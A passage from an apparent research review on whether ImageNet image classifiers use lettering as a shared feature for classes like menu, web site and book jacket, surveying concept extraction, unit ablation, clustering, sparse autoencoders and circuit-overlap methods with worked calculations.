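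The 2025 results weaken any argument that networks must rely on lettering because they are biased towards texture. They do not weaken the BagNet finding, which requires only that local patterns provide much of the evidence. But that finding may apply less well to some recent networks, which depend less on local shape and may use evidence other than the letters. EfficientNet and MobileNet variants still depended strongly on local shape.

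### A dictionary of concepts for each class

BagNets make a network easier to explain by restricting it. The concept page for book jacket belongs to LENS, a website from Serre Lab at Brown University that attempts to explain an ordinary network without restricting it. According to Serre Lab's *LENS Project*, the network is a ResNet-50, and the site has a page for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes showing the ten most important concepts the network uses for that class. For espresso, these include black coffee, foam, latte art patterns and the cup's handle, which the site calls a bias.

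*LENS Method* describes the procedure. For each class, it starts from the images that the network assigns to that class, whether or not this is the correct label. A photograph like the miniskirt would therefore contribute to the dictionary for book jacket if this ResNet-50 made the same mistake. The concepts come from a technique that Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, introduced. It passes crops of the images through the network and collects their activations in a table $A$, with one row for each crop and one column for each unit. It then looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to $A$:

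$$A \approx UW, \qquad U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0$$

In this non-negative matrix factorisation, each row of $W$ is a concept, meaning a pattern of activation across the units, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of every concept in one crop. Because no entry can be negative, concepts cannot cancel one another, which tends to produce recognisable parts. The concepts have no names, so a person has to look at the crops with the highest values in $U$ for a concept and decide what they have in common. For "chain saw", the conference version, *CRAFT* (2023), lists the engine and the blade but also a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

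The next step is to rank the concepts by importance. CRAFT does this with Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the network's output comes from varying each concept. LENS can use a simpler calculation because it takes the activations from the last layer, where the logit is a weighted sum. If an image contains an amount $u_k$ of concept $k$, that concept contributes

$$u_k\sum_j W_{kj}\,w_{cj}$$

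to the logit of class $c$. An importance of 30 per cent means that the concept supplies 30 per cent of the sum of the logits over all images assigned to the class. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) provides the theory behind these scores and introduces a map that places images close together if the network classified them for similar reasons.

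LENS compares concepts by the cosine of the angle between their rows in $W$, and by this measure book jacket matched no other class. Serre Lab's *Basenji (253)*, the page for a breed of dog, reports 32 similar concepts, presumably other dogs, so the last layer of the same network clearly retains some similarities. This makes it less convincing to attribute the result for book jacket to the layer, where training tends to push classes apart, although dogs resemble one another far more closely than a menu resembles a book jacket.

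Because cosine similarity is the same in both directions, the result for book jacket also means that the pages for menu and web site can't show a concept similar to one of book jacket's, unless the site applies different thresholds to different pages. Menu and web site could still have concepts similar to each other's.

All three classes could still share a text feature even though book jacket had no match, since each concept may mix lettering with its surroundings. Suppose a book jacket concept is equal parts lettering and portrait, a menu concept is equal parts lettering and price column, and the three ingredients are at right angles to one another. The cosine between the two concepts is then 0.5, or 0.2 if lettering has half the weight of the other ingredient in each. CRAFT can split a concept into simpler ones by repeating the factorisation in an earlier layer, which might separate the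 lettering from the portrait, but LENS uses only the last layer.

A match between two concepts would not prove much either. The cosine between concepts with no negative entries is always at least zero, and it can be well above that even when they are unrelated. For two unrelated concepts with 2,048 entries drawn at random from an exponential distribution, it would also be about 0.5. And since LENS builds a separate dictionary for each class, even two nearly identical concepts could be activated by different features earlier in the network, such as rows of fine print on menus and large letters on web sites.

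Another LENS score fits the question better because it compares each concept with the weights of every class, not only with the concepts of other classes. If a lettering concept from the book jacket dictionary also aligned well with the weights for menu and web site, it would be a shared feature even if neither the menu nor the web site dictionary contained a match. Establishing that the network depends on it would still require an ablation.

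## What fails when word-selective units are switched off

Researchers found units that respond to lettering soon after they began to look inside networks trained on ImageNet. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) traced activations in an eight-layer classifier back to the pixels that caused them. They set every activation in a layer to zero except one, then ran the lower layers in reverse to show only the structures that caused it. One unit in the third layer responded to text. The paper lists it with a unit for mesh patterns as examples of units that capture similar textures.

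They also moved a grey square across photographs and recorded how the network's output changed. In a photograph of a car, the most active unit in the fifth layer responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. A text feature can therefore be highly active in an image and contribute little to the choice of class.

In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) watched the activations of a similar network while they moved objects in front of a webcam. They found detectors for text, faces, flowers and fruit in the fourth and fifth layers. They think the network learns to identify text because it is useful partial information for the final decision. They also found that the images that activate a unit most can be misleading. Judging by its top nine images, one unit seemed to detect dog faces, but it also responded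 to flowers on a blanket.

A similar doubt applies to a unit in GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* labels it "Text, rivets". Rivets and printed letters both form rows of small, evenly spaced marks, so the unit may detect such rows rather than letters. Or it may respond to two unrelated things, as some units in slightly later layers do.

### A test borrowed from brain imaging

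Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, measured what a network loses without its text units, which none of the work above did. They used an AlexNet that they had trained on ImageNet's photographs without the labels. Their training method, Barlow Twins, passes two distorted versions of each photograph through the network. It trains the network to make each output value agree between the two versions and to keep different output values uncorrelated. The method uses no classes, so any text feature must come from the photographs themselves.

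The procedure for finding word-selective units comes from neuroscience, where it is used to locate areas of the visual cortex. The network received 288 greyscale pictures each of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and words, as well as 144 scrambled pictures. A unit counted as word-selective if its activation was significantly higher for words than for each of the other five kinds of picture.

In fc6, the first fully connected layer, 35.7 per cent of units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words. In an untrained AlexNet with random weights, 14.6 per cent were, so passing the selectivity test is fairly weak evidence that a network has learned anything. However, the untrained network's units were less selective, and only the trained network's units kept their preferences on a second set of 400 colour pictures with more varied objects.

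Even in the trained network, a word-selective unit is not active only on words. If a $t$-test compares two groups of 288 pictures, then

$$t = d\sqrt{\tfrac{288}{2}} = 12d$$

where $d$ is the difference between the group means in standard deviations. The word-selective units had an average $t$ of 8.12, which gives a $d$ of about 0.68. If the activations were normally distributed, a random picture of a word would activate such a unit more than a random picture of another kind only about 68 per cent of the time.

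Prince and colleagues also found word-selective units in an AlexNet trained with a different label-free method and in one trained on ImageNet's labels. Lu and Wang (2025), in *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks*, confirmed that such units also appear in a ResNet-50 trained on labels. In a late layer, 1.23 per cent of units were selective for words, about as many as for bodies and fewer than the 2.01 per cent for faces. When they trained the network further to produce representations of language as well as labels, the share of word-selective units rose to 6.32 per cent, but the units became less selective.

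### Insects, padlocks, wallets and dust jackets

The self-supervised AlexNet had no class outputs, so Prince and colleagues added them to measure recognition. They froze the network and trained one layer of weights from its last hidden layer to the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with a penalty that kept most of these weights close to zero. The correct class was among the five highest-scoring for 61.5 per cent of validation images. They then set the word-selective units in all seven hidden layers to zero and measured the accuracy for each class again, without retraining. They did the same for the units selective for faces, bodies and scenes.

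Ablating the word-selective units reduced accuracy most for insect classes and for objects such as padlock, wallet and dust jacket. "Dust jacket" is another name for ImageNet's book jacket class, which BagNet recognised mainly by its lettering, so evidence from two very different methods links this class to text. If the units carry a shared text feature, ablating them should also reduce accuracy for menu and web site. Prince and colleagues do not mention either among their examples of badly affected classes, but a class can lose a good deal of accuracy without being among the worst affected.

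Ablating different kinds of units hurt different classes. Across the 1,000 classes, the accuracy losses from ablating word-selective units were almost uncorrelated with those from ablating face-selective units (correlation −0.08). The ten classes hurt most by ablating face-selective units lost 53.2 percentage points on average, but gained 2.4 points when scene-selective units were ablated instead. Prince and colleagues chose these ten classes using half of the validation images and measured the losses on the other half. Each half has only 25 images per class, so one image changes a class's accuracy by 4 points. If the same images had been used to choose the classes and measure their losses, the largest losses would have been partly due to chance.

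They also tested whether the classes that activate a set of selective units most are the ones that depend on it most, by correlating each class's average activation of the units before the ablation with its change in accuracy afterwards. The mean correlation was −0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.08. If these figures summarise the four kinds of unit, the correlation for words alone must lie between about −0.43 and −0.71. A correlation of −0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation between classes, so exceptions like the lettering on the car are quite possible.

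As a control, Prince and colleagues ablated the same number of random units in each layer. The correlation fell to nearly zero, and the losses no longer differed meaningfully between classes. The pattern therefore depends on which units are ablated, not just how many.

The selective units in different layers also depend on one another. When Prince and colleagues ablated only those in the first five layers, the sixth layer responded much less to the kind of picture those units select for. This suggests that a circuit for words runs through several layers, but they did not test whether these units are sufficient without the rest of the network.

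Some details of the method may have made the insects look worse relative to the text classes. Prince and colleagues counted each position of a convolutional channel as a separate unit, so an ablation could switch off a channel in the middle of the picture and leave it working near the edges. Insects usually sit near the middle of a photograph, while the print on a menu may fill the whole page. The top-5 measure may also have contributed, because ImageNet has 27 insect classes but fewer classes that are easily confused with a menu. When an ablation removes some of the evidence for a beetle, five other insect classes can easily score higher.

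### Why insects?

Prince and colleagues suggest that the result may simply reflect the scarcity of letters and words in ImageNet, or that early experience with thin-lined objects, such as insects, may provide features that a visual system later reuses for letters. They cite a brain-imaging finding that the occipital word-form area, a region of the human visual cortex that responds to writing, responds more strongly to insects than to chairs or cars.

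Both explanations could be true. If lettering is rare in the training images, a unit for thin lines may be the closest thing to a text detector that the network develops. The brain-imaging test would not distinguish the two, because all the pictures in its "object" category were cars and guitars. A unit that responds to thin dark lines on a pale background could easily respond more strongly to words than to any of the five other kinds of picture, and it would also help the network detect the legs and antennae of a beetle.

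Ablating the face-selective units, by comparison, impaired recognition of several dog breeds, and also of seat belts and cradles, whose photographs often include people. Dogs have faces, so all of these classes fit the label "face-selective". Padlocks and wallets may be similar to seat belts, since many padlocks have a maker's name or a dial of numbers, and wallets often contain printed cards. Insects rarely appear with writing, so they are the best evidence that at least some of the word-selective units detect strokes.

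Changing the training images could help distinguish between the explanations. If the scarcity of text is responsible, adding photographs with lettering should produce units that prefer letters to insects. If letters reuse features first learned from thin-lined objects, a network trained without such objects should develop fewer word-selective units, or develop them later. Prince and colleagues propose such controlled changes and mention image collections with all faces blurred. Training a network on a version of ImageNet with all lettering blurred would show how many word-selective units it develops without seeing any words.

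Agrawal and Dehaene (2024), in *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks*, ran an experiment close to the first of these. They trained networks on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, then added 1,000 written words as classes and continued training. Networks trained only on ImageNet had an average of 4.2 script-selective units in the penultimate layer, compared with 40 to 100 in those also trained on words. This supports the idea that ImageNet contains too little text for many specialised units to form. But the comparison pictures were of categories such as faces and objects, so the counts do not show whether the new units had stopped responding to insects.

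Some units in the word-trained networks also responded to scripts the networks had never seen, depending on the shapes of the characters. The network trained on English had more units selective for Malayalam than for Chinese, presumably because English and Malayalam both have rounded characters. So a unit that specialises in writing can also respond to strokes that only resemble the letters it has learned.

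### Pictures that would separate letters from strokes

A more direct approach is to show the same units pictures that differ only in the property of interest. False fonts, for example, are invented characters made from the same kinds of stroke as real letters. The table gives the expected responses of three idealised units.

| Picture | Stroke detector | Detector of text presence | Unit for text content |
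|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar word | High | High | High for certain words |
| The same letters in scrambled order | High | High | Changed |
| The word in a false font | High | Probably high | Low |
| The strokes of the word, scattered | High | Low | Low |
| A fence or an insect's legs | High | Low | Low |
| A solid bar of the same size | Low | Low | Low |

False fonts can show whether a unit depends on real letters. They are less useful for telling whether it responds to the presence of text or just to strokes, because a false font looks much like an unfamiliar script. Scattered strokes are a better test of this because they keep the lines but remove the characters.

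Agrawal and Dehaene used a stricter test on their French network. They placed a letter that a unit preferred among letters that it did not, as in "oxxx" and "xoxx", and moved the whole string across the picture. Both strings contain the same strokes, so a unit that responds only to "xoxx", wherever it appears, must represent the order of the letters. In the penultimate layer, 83.1 per cent of the units they tested depended on a letter's place in the word. The network was trained to recognise words, and there is no reason to expect the same result from one trained only on ImageNet.

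More recent studies have mostly used controls that correspond to the last row of the table. Lu and Wang argue that their scrambled pictures rule out low- and mid-level visual features as the cause of word selectivity. This claim seems too strong, since scrambling a picture of a word breaks up its strokes as well as its letters. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) compares printed words with filled rectangles of the same colour, position and approximate size. The rectangles show whether a network is responding only to a word's length, but they have no strokes either.

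Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, used a more careful control. They printed each word on 96 photographs and made a second version of every image in which a textured patch replaced the letters. The patch came from phase scrambling, which preserves the amount of detail at each scale but destroys the lines. If $f$ is the network's output, $x_s$ a photograph, $w$ the word and $\tilde w_s$ its scrambled version, the effect of the word is

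$$\hat\tau_w = \frac{1}{96}\sum_{s=1}^{96}\big[f(x_s \oplus w) - f(x_s \oplus \tilde w_s)\big]$$

where $\oplus$ means printing one on the other. They then subtracted the average over all words, which removes whatever response the words have in common, including any general response to text presence. The remainder shows how the network distinguishes one word from another.

Much of this remainder can come from the shapes alone, because a network can respond similarly to words that look alike without recognising any letters. Gjølbye and colleagues checked how often a word's ten nearest neighbours included a partner that differed by one letter, such as "touch" for "torch". An untrained network succeeded for 33 per cent of words, compared with 0.6 per cent by chance, because the two images are nearly identical. DINOv2, a family of networks trained on images without labels or captions, succeeded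 for 35 to 44 per cent, but it found the related form of a word, such as "roads" for "road", less than 10 per cent of the time.

In the two largest networks of the next generation, DINOv3, the ten words nearest to a country's name included its capital for 60 per cent of countries, compared with at most 2 per cent in DINOv2. In one of the two, the effect of printing the name of an ImageNet class, such as "tiger", most closely matched photographs of that class for more than half of the 200 names tested. So training on images alone can produce a representation of text content, which earlier results gave little reason to expect. However, these networks are not classifiers with fixed labels, and their training images came mainly from public Instagram posts, which may contain more useful text than ImageNet does. If a classifier learned to represent text content in this way, it could use lettering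 to separate images with different words, as well as to group images that contain any text.

Comparisons between symbols and letters, and between random consonants, invented words and real words, come closer to the upper rows of the table. *Convolutional networks can model the functional modulation of the MEG responses* uses them to compare networks with magnetic recordings of the human brain during reading. The researchers changed the design and training of an ordinary image classifier until it reproduced the differences in the brain's responses. The successful model needed random noise in its activations and training on a large vocabulary of written words. This suggests that learning to classify objects is not enough to reproduce the full pattern, but a match with brain recordings does not show which ImageNet classes depend on which units.

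Even in people who can read, the brain areas that respond to words respond to more than text. *Prototypes of the Mind* (2026) reports that clocks, stop signs and the fronts of buses with visible lettering activate the occipital word-form area. A neighbouring region, the visual word-form area, unexpectedly responded to many images of food. This may be because the dense textures and repeated round shapes in food resemble strings of letters. If so, a preference for words over faces and cars is weak evidence of a pure text detector, in a brain as well as in a network.

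For an ImageNet classifier, the most informative experiment would be to switch off only the units that respond more to letters and false fonts than to scattered strokes. If book jackets, menus and web sites then became harder to recognise while insects did not, the units would carry a shared text feature. If accuracy on insects fell just as much, the shared feature would be closer to one for thin lines.

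## How methods find groups of classes, and whether text forms one

Researchers can start with lettering and ablate word-selective units to find the classes that depend on it. They can also start with the groups of classes that a network forms and check whether menu, web site and book jacket share one. A brief search found no published group containing all three. This is only weak evidence against a text group, because the closest studies mostly discuss animals, vehicles and weapons, and some of their measures would make a text group hard to detect.

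### Reordering a table of confusions

The most direct method uses only the classifier's mistakes. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* counts how often networks such as GoogLeNet label a validation image of one class as another. It puts the counts in a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, then arranges both in the same order so that classes often confused with each other are neighbours. A group of classes then appears as a dense square block on the diagonal. Repeating the procedure inside a block reveals smaller groups.

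Two blocks, one of natural objects and one of artefacts, contained more than 98 per cent of the errors. Some errors would fall inside the blocks by chance, but if the blocks held 400 and 600 classes, for example, only 52 per cent of random errors would.

Errors outside the blocks are confusions between apparently unrelated classes. Several involve classes in different branches of WordNet, which separates "sunglass" from "sunglasses", although they are the same thing, and also separates two groups of fruit that networks often confuse. Networks also often confuse an object with its part, such as a desktop computer with its monitor. The researchers estimate that such problems with the class list affect about 5 per cent of classes, but they name no group of text classes.

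A small group could easily go unnoticed. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, and the researchers' view of frequent confusions left out every pair of classes with fewer than ten errors. If a network labelled three of the 50 menus as web sites, that view would omit the errors. The true error rate could also be anywhere from about 1 to 17 per cent. The table changes during training as well. AlexNet's major blocks were visible after one pass through the training images, but its final errors were mostly within narrow groups. Since the theory of training predicts that text classes separate late, a text group may be easier to find in a table from early in training.

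Even a clear block would not show that text was the cause. A screenshot of an online bookshop contains both a web site and book jackets, so a network might confuse these classes because both are in the picture. Changing the images gives better evidence. When the researchers converted the photographs to greyscale, GoogLeNet mistook food for tableware, cookware and containers. Its precision on dishes fell by 67 per cent, compared with only 1 per cent on measuring instruments. One could similarly blur the lettering. If text causes the confusions among menus, web sites and book jackets, the network should then confuse them less with each other, even if it makes more mistakes overall.

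The same paper also offers a way to get from a group to individual units. It defines the relevance of a unit to a group as

$$R = \frac{q_{\text{group}}}{q_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $q_{\text{group}}$ is the lower quartile of the unit's responses to the group's images and $q_{\text{rest}}$ is the upper quartile of its responses to all other images. If the value is above 1, three quarters of the group's images activate the unit more strongly than three quarters of all other images do. Some units in a late layer of GoogLeNet separated wheeled vehicles from other classes in this way, but no unit did so for devices. Calculating the relevance for menu, web site and book jacket would be a quick way to find candidate text units. A high value could also come from a detector of pale rectangles, so these units would still need testing with false fonts and scattered strokes.

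### Clustering the activations

A table of confusions cannot reveal classes that a network represents alike but still tells apart in its final layer. Clustering can, because it works on the activations. The first step is to pass images through the network and record the list of activations at one layer for each image. Every image starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges two clusters. In Ward's method, a common choice, it picks the pair $A$ and $B$ with the smallest

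$$\Delta = \frac{n_A n_B}{n_A+n_B}\,\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of images in the clusters and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are their average activations. $\Delta$ is the amount by which the merger increases the total squared distance between the images and the centres of their clusters.

Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, used this method to split groups rather than find them. They trained networks on broad classes, each made of several ImageNet classes, and then clustered the images within each broad class to see whether the original classes reappeared. One training set had 13 broad classes of four ImageNet classes each. The clusters matched the original classes poorly when the broad classes followed a natural hierarchy. Assigning the ImageNet classes to broad classes at random improved the match substantially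 in both ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

Nguyen and Kornblith suggest that a network can recognise a broad class by features its members share, but that it learns separate features for each member if they have little in common. To test whether text is such a shared feature, researchers could train one network with menu, web site and book jacket under a single label, and others with each of the three merged with unrelated classes that show no lettering. If networks recognise the text classes mainly by a shared feature, the three should be harder to separate when they have the same label than when they have different ones. This would show that the network treats the classes as similar, but the shared feature could still be a pale rectangle rather than text. Repeating the experiment with blurred lettering would help to show which it is.

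The outcome would depend on the layer, the architecture and the training run. In Nguyen and Kornblith's experiments, deeper layers generally gave better clusters, but quality varied even between neighbouring layers. Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, gave worse clusters than ResNets of similar accuracy. Repeated training runs recovered the original classes about equally well but sorted the images into clusters very inconsistently. A cluster of menus and web sites in a single network could therefore be an accident of that run.

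Ward's method merges clusters until every class is in one, so menu, web site and book jacket always end up together. Whether they form a text group depends on how many other classes are in the smallest cluster that contains all three. If it contains 300 others, it is not a text group.

A network can also have a text feature without forming a text cluster. Suppose the activation vectors for menu, web site and plate each have length 1. Menu has a component of 0.5 for lettering and 0.6 for a laid table. Web site shares only the lettering component, and plate shares only the table component. The cosine similarity is then $0.5^2 = 0.25$ between menu and web site, and $0.6^2 = 0.36$ between menu and plate. Clustering by cosine similarity therefore joins menu with plate first, even though the network represents lettering in the same way for menus and web sites.

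### Listing the classes that activate a feature

Sparse autoencoders avoid this problem because the same menu can activate one feature for lettering and another for the table. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one for each of the 40 layers of a DINOv2 network. Each rewrote a layer's summary of the image, $x$, as a list $z$ of 12,288 features, most of them zero, and minimised

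$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction from the features and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using many of them.

For each feature, Olson and colleagues listed the set $C$ of ImageNet classes that activated it and found the narrowest WordNet category $h$ that contained them all. The feature's *coverage* is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|C|}{|L(h)|}$$

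where $L(h)$ is the set of all ImageNet classes in that category. In layer 24, most features were active either on a single class or on many dissimilar ones. One exception was active on seven species of bird and had a coverage of 0.119, which implies 59 bird classes in all. In layer 36, 90 features were active on more than one class and had a coverage of 1, including features for whales, woodwind instruments and warships. The paper's discussion credits early layers with the closer match to WordNet, but its results show that the match improves in later ones.

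Coverage is a poor measure for finding a text feature. WordNet places menu among foods, so the narrowest category that also includes web site and book jacket must include nearly all 1,000 classes. A feature active on these three classes alone would have a coverage of about 0.003. If there were twenty text classes and a feature was active on exactly those, its coverage would still be only 0.02. A perfect text feature would therefore look much like a feature with no consistent meaning. Olson and colleagues recognise a similar problem, that a single unrelated class can ruin the score of an otherwise coherent feature. A search for text features should therefore start with low-coverage features and check whether classes with lettering dominate their lists.

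In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) compared two features that show how hard such lists can be to interpret. Their autoencoder rewrote the output of the image part of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, and they examined its features on photos of 200 bird species. Feature 511 was active on 29 of 30 photos of western gulls and on most photos of several other gulls. Feature 3067 was active on a wider range of species, and the researchers interpret it as a head-and-throat pattern shared by unrelated birds.

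| Feature 511 | Photographs that activate it | Feature 3067 | Photographs that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western gull | 97% | Ringed kingfisher | 60% |
| California gull | 90% | White-breasted kingfisher | 40% |
| Herring gull | 83% | Belted kingfisher | 30% |
| Mallard | 77% | Scissor-tailed flycatcher | 23% |
| Least tern | 77% | Laysan albatross | 13% |

The contrast is less clear than this interpretation suggests. A mallard is a duck, so feature 511 may represent grey upper parts and white underparts rather than gulls. Four of the five classes that most often activate feature 3067 are kingfishers, so its list also partly follows taxonomy. A text feature's list would probably be similarly mixed, perhaps with menus and web sites near the top and some packets and picture frames further down.

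Comparing photographs within each class would make the cause clearer. For a feature $k$ and a class $c$, one could calculate

$$D_{kc} = P(k\text{ active} \mid c,\ \text{text}) - P(k\text{ active} \mid c,\ \text{no text})$$

If a feature were active on 80 per cent of printed packets but only 10 per cent of blank ones, $D_{kc}$ would be 0.7. A feature that simply responded to packets would not show this difference. The same result for envelopes and book jackets would be good evidence of a shared text feature. Pairs of pictures that differ only in their lettering would be better evidence, because printed and blank packets may also differ in colour or age.

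A text feature in the dictionary may also have little influence on classification. Chatzoudis and colleagues point out that the features most useful for reconstructing activations need not be the most useful for choosing a class. Amplifying every active feature raised CLIP's accuracy by up to 4.1 percentage points, whereas selecting features using the true labels of similar images raised it by up to 21.4. The larger gain probably came more from the labels than from the autoencoder, because CLIP Steering gained 20.2 points on the same task with the same kind of labels. Still, nothing in training an autoencoder only to reconstruct activations favours features that affect the choice of class.

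### An autoencoder that assigns classes to its features

Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *ClasSAE*, addressed this problem by using class labels during training. Their autoencoder has 16,384 features and learns a table $M$ alongside them, in which $M_{ic}$ is close to 1 if feature $i$ is assigned to class $c$ and close to 0 if it is not. For each image, the score of a class is the share of active features assigned to it:

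$$s_c = \frac{1}{\hat{k}}\sum_i p_i M_{ic}$$

where $\hat{k}$ is the number of active features and $p_i$ is close to 1 for those features and close to 0 for the rest. If an image activates 40 features, and 25 of them are assigned to menu, the score for menu is about 0.63. Training increases the score of the correct class.

A feature can belong to several classes. The table has a fixed number of assignments, but training decides how to divide them among the features. For the simplest version of the method, Stępień and colleagues prove that the best table assigns a class to a feature whenever the feature makes up a large enough share of that class's active features, with the same threshold for the whole table. A feature active on nearly all menus, web sites and book jackets would therefore be assigned to all three, while a feature for columns of prices might be assigned to menu alone.

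The version used in the experiments passes the scores through a softmax, which also lowers the scores of wrong classes. As in an ordinary classifier, the training signal on a shared text feature therefore fades once the scores distinguish the group from other classes. Stępień and colleagues report that this version also produced a mixture of specialised and shared features.

Their editing method removes a class from the activations by deleting the features assigned to that class alone and leaving shared features in place. Erasing the menu class would delete the price-column feature but keep the text feature, so lettering would still count as evidence for web sites and book jackets. This is sensible for editing, but it cannot show how much the text feature contributes. Finding that out would require deleting the text feature, keeping the specialised ones and measuring accuracy on all three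 classes.

A row of the table that included menu, web site and book jacket would also need a baseline. Each feature has 40 classes on average, or 4 per cent of the 1,000. If every feature had exactly 40 and the assignments were random, the expected number of features with any particular three classes would be

$$16{,}384 \times 0.04^3 \approx 1.05$$

So one such feature would not be surprising, but twenty would be much harder to explain by chance if all of them were more active on pictures with lettering than on matched pictures without it.

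The assignments seem to reflect real differences between the classes. Stępień and colleagues compared the learned table with one estimated from the ImageNet validation images, and the mean cosine between rows was 0.82 to 0.85. It was at most 0.56 for ordinary autoencoders and 0.02 after training with shuffled labels. But the labels also shape the features, so a shared text feature in ClasSAE would show that CLIP's activations contain information about text that helps to identify these classes, not that CLIP already groups them.

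### Measuring the overlap between circuits

Circuits are the routes a network takes to reach a class, so two classes that depend on the same text feature should have overlapping circuits. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) developed a method for finding circuits in vision transformers. In these networks, attention heads move information between patches of the image, and blocks called MLPs process each patch separately. Each component adds its output to a running total that later components take as input. An *edge* is a connection from one component to a later one.

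The researchers started with 128 correctly classified photographs of a class and a second version of each in which software had removed the object and filled the gap with plausible background. They ran the network on both versions. Then they went through the edges one at a time, replacing the signal from the original photograph with the signal from the altered one. If $r_u(x)$ is the output of component $u$ for the original and $r_u(\tilde{x})$ its output for the altered version, component $v$ receives

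$$\text{in}_v = \sum_u \big[\,i_{uv}\,r_u(x) + (1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde{x})\,\big]$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 for edges still in the circuit and 0 for the rest. If removing an edge barely affected the score of the class, they left it out for good. On a transformer trained on ImageNet's labels, circuits with fewer than 10 per cent of the edges kept nearly all the accuracy on their class.

They compared circuits by *Jaccard similarity*, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. In OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, the Pembroke corgi's circuit was much more similar to the Cardigan corgi's than to the revolver's or the tench's. The revolver's circuit was closest to those for the rifle and the assault rifle. The paper also lists the settings it used for 20 classes, which do not include menu, web site or book jacket.

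Suppose someone found circuits of 200 edges each for menu and web site, with 80 edges in common. Together they contain $200+200-80=320$ different edges, so their similarity is $80/320=0.25$. If 50 of the common edges occur in the circuit of every class, perhaps because they carry basic information about contrast and position, they say nothing about text. Without them, each circuit has 150 edges and the two share 30, so the similarity is

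$$\frac{30}{150+150-30} = \frac{30}{270} \approx 0.11$$

So more than half of the original figure came from edges needed for every class. A raw overlap therefore means little without a baseline, such as the overlap between the menu class and many classes whose images show no lettering.

The similarity expected by chance gives a lower reference point. A transformer with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer has roughly 2,000 edges under the paper's definitions, so two random circuits of 200 edges would share about 20 of them, a similarity of 0.05. The upper reference point is below 1 because two circuits for the same class also differ. When Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search with different photographs of a class, they found similarities of 0.6 to 0.8, or 150 to 178 shared edges for circuits of 200 edges. They attribute the differences to redundancy, since several overlapping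 circuits can do the same job.

Differences in circuit size can also distort the comparison. If a circuit of 100 edges lies entirely inside one of 400, their similarity is only 0.25. The researchers chose the threshold for removing edges separately for each class, and in the ImageNet transformer the listed thresholds differ by a factor of more than four. A low similarity between menu and web site could therefore mean only that one circuit is much larger than the other.

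Two classes can also share an edge without sharing a feature, because each edge carries a signal of several hundred numbers. The same edge might carry information about lettering for menus and about a screen's border for web sites. The altered photographs lack the whole object, so a menu's circuit includes whatever the network uses to recognise its paper and outline as well as its print.

The method can isolate lettering if the two versions of the photograph differ in nothing else. Żukowska and colleagues made such pairs for OpenCLIP by printing misleading words on photographs. Suppressing the signal for the added text along the resulting circuits cut the share of images that OpenCLIP labelled as the large word printed on them from 39.1 to 2.8 per cent. Doing the same along random circuits of the same size had no comparable effect. For the three text classes, one could instead erase only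 the lettering from real menus, web sites and book jackets. If the resulting circuits overlapped more than those of unrelated classes, that would be evidence that the text classes share a route for text.

### Telling closeness from cause

With ordinary photographs, confusions between classes and clusters of classes can show only that the classes are close. The lists of classes for autoencoder features and the overlap of circuits show no more than that on their own, but both identify parts of the network that researchers can switch off. These two methods could show that text makes the classes close if researchers also used pictures that differ only in their lettering.

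Suppose a classifier recognises 80 per cent of ordinary menus, but only 60 per cent once a suspected text feature is switched off. On the same menus with the lettering erased, it recognises 62 per cent with the feature and 61 per cent without it. The effect that depends on lettering is then

$$(80-60)-(62-61)=19 \text{ percentage points}$$

If the feature instead detected pale rectangles, switching it off should hurt recognition of menus with their text erased about as much as recognition of ordinary menus. If switching it off also hurt recognition of ordinary web sites and book jackets more than of versions with their text erased, that would show that the network uses the feature to recognize all three classes from their lettering. This would be true even if the network never confused the classes and no clustering method grouped them together.

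## Text that is incidental to the object

Lettering is arguably part of what makes something a book jacket, so a classifier that relies on it there is not making a mistake. But lettering can also predict a label only because of how someone gathered the training images. Researchers deliberately created such a link in one experiment by writing class names on photographs. ImageNet contains an accidental one, since many of its pictures of cardboard boxes carry Chinese watermarks.

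### Describing units in words

Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, introduced MILAN, a program that describes each unit of a network in a few words, and used it to find units that respond to text. MILAN starts with the 15 images that activate a unit most and marks the regions where the activation is highest. It then scores candidate descriptions $d$ by their weighted pointwise mutual information with this set of regions, $E$:

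$$\text{wpmi}(d) = \log p(d\mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

Here $p(d\mid E)$ is the estimated probability that a person would describe these regions as $d$, and $p(d)$ is the probability that a person would use $d$ for any unit at all. The second term favours specific descriptions over vague ones. Hernandez and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.2, because giving this term its full weight tended to produce ungrammatical descriptions.

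Suppose people would describe the regions as "objects" with probability 0.02 and as "words and letters" with probability 0.015. Suppose they also use "objects" for 1 per cent of all units, but "words and letters" for only 0.05 per cent. "Objects" then scores −2.99 and "words and letters" scores −2.68, so MILAN chooses "words and letters" even though "objects" is the more likely answer. Both kinds of probability come from networks trained on human descriptions of about 20,000 units, each described by three people.

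### Class names written on photographs

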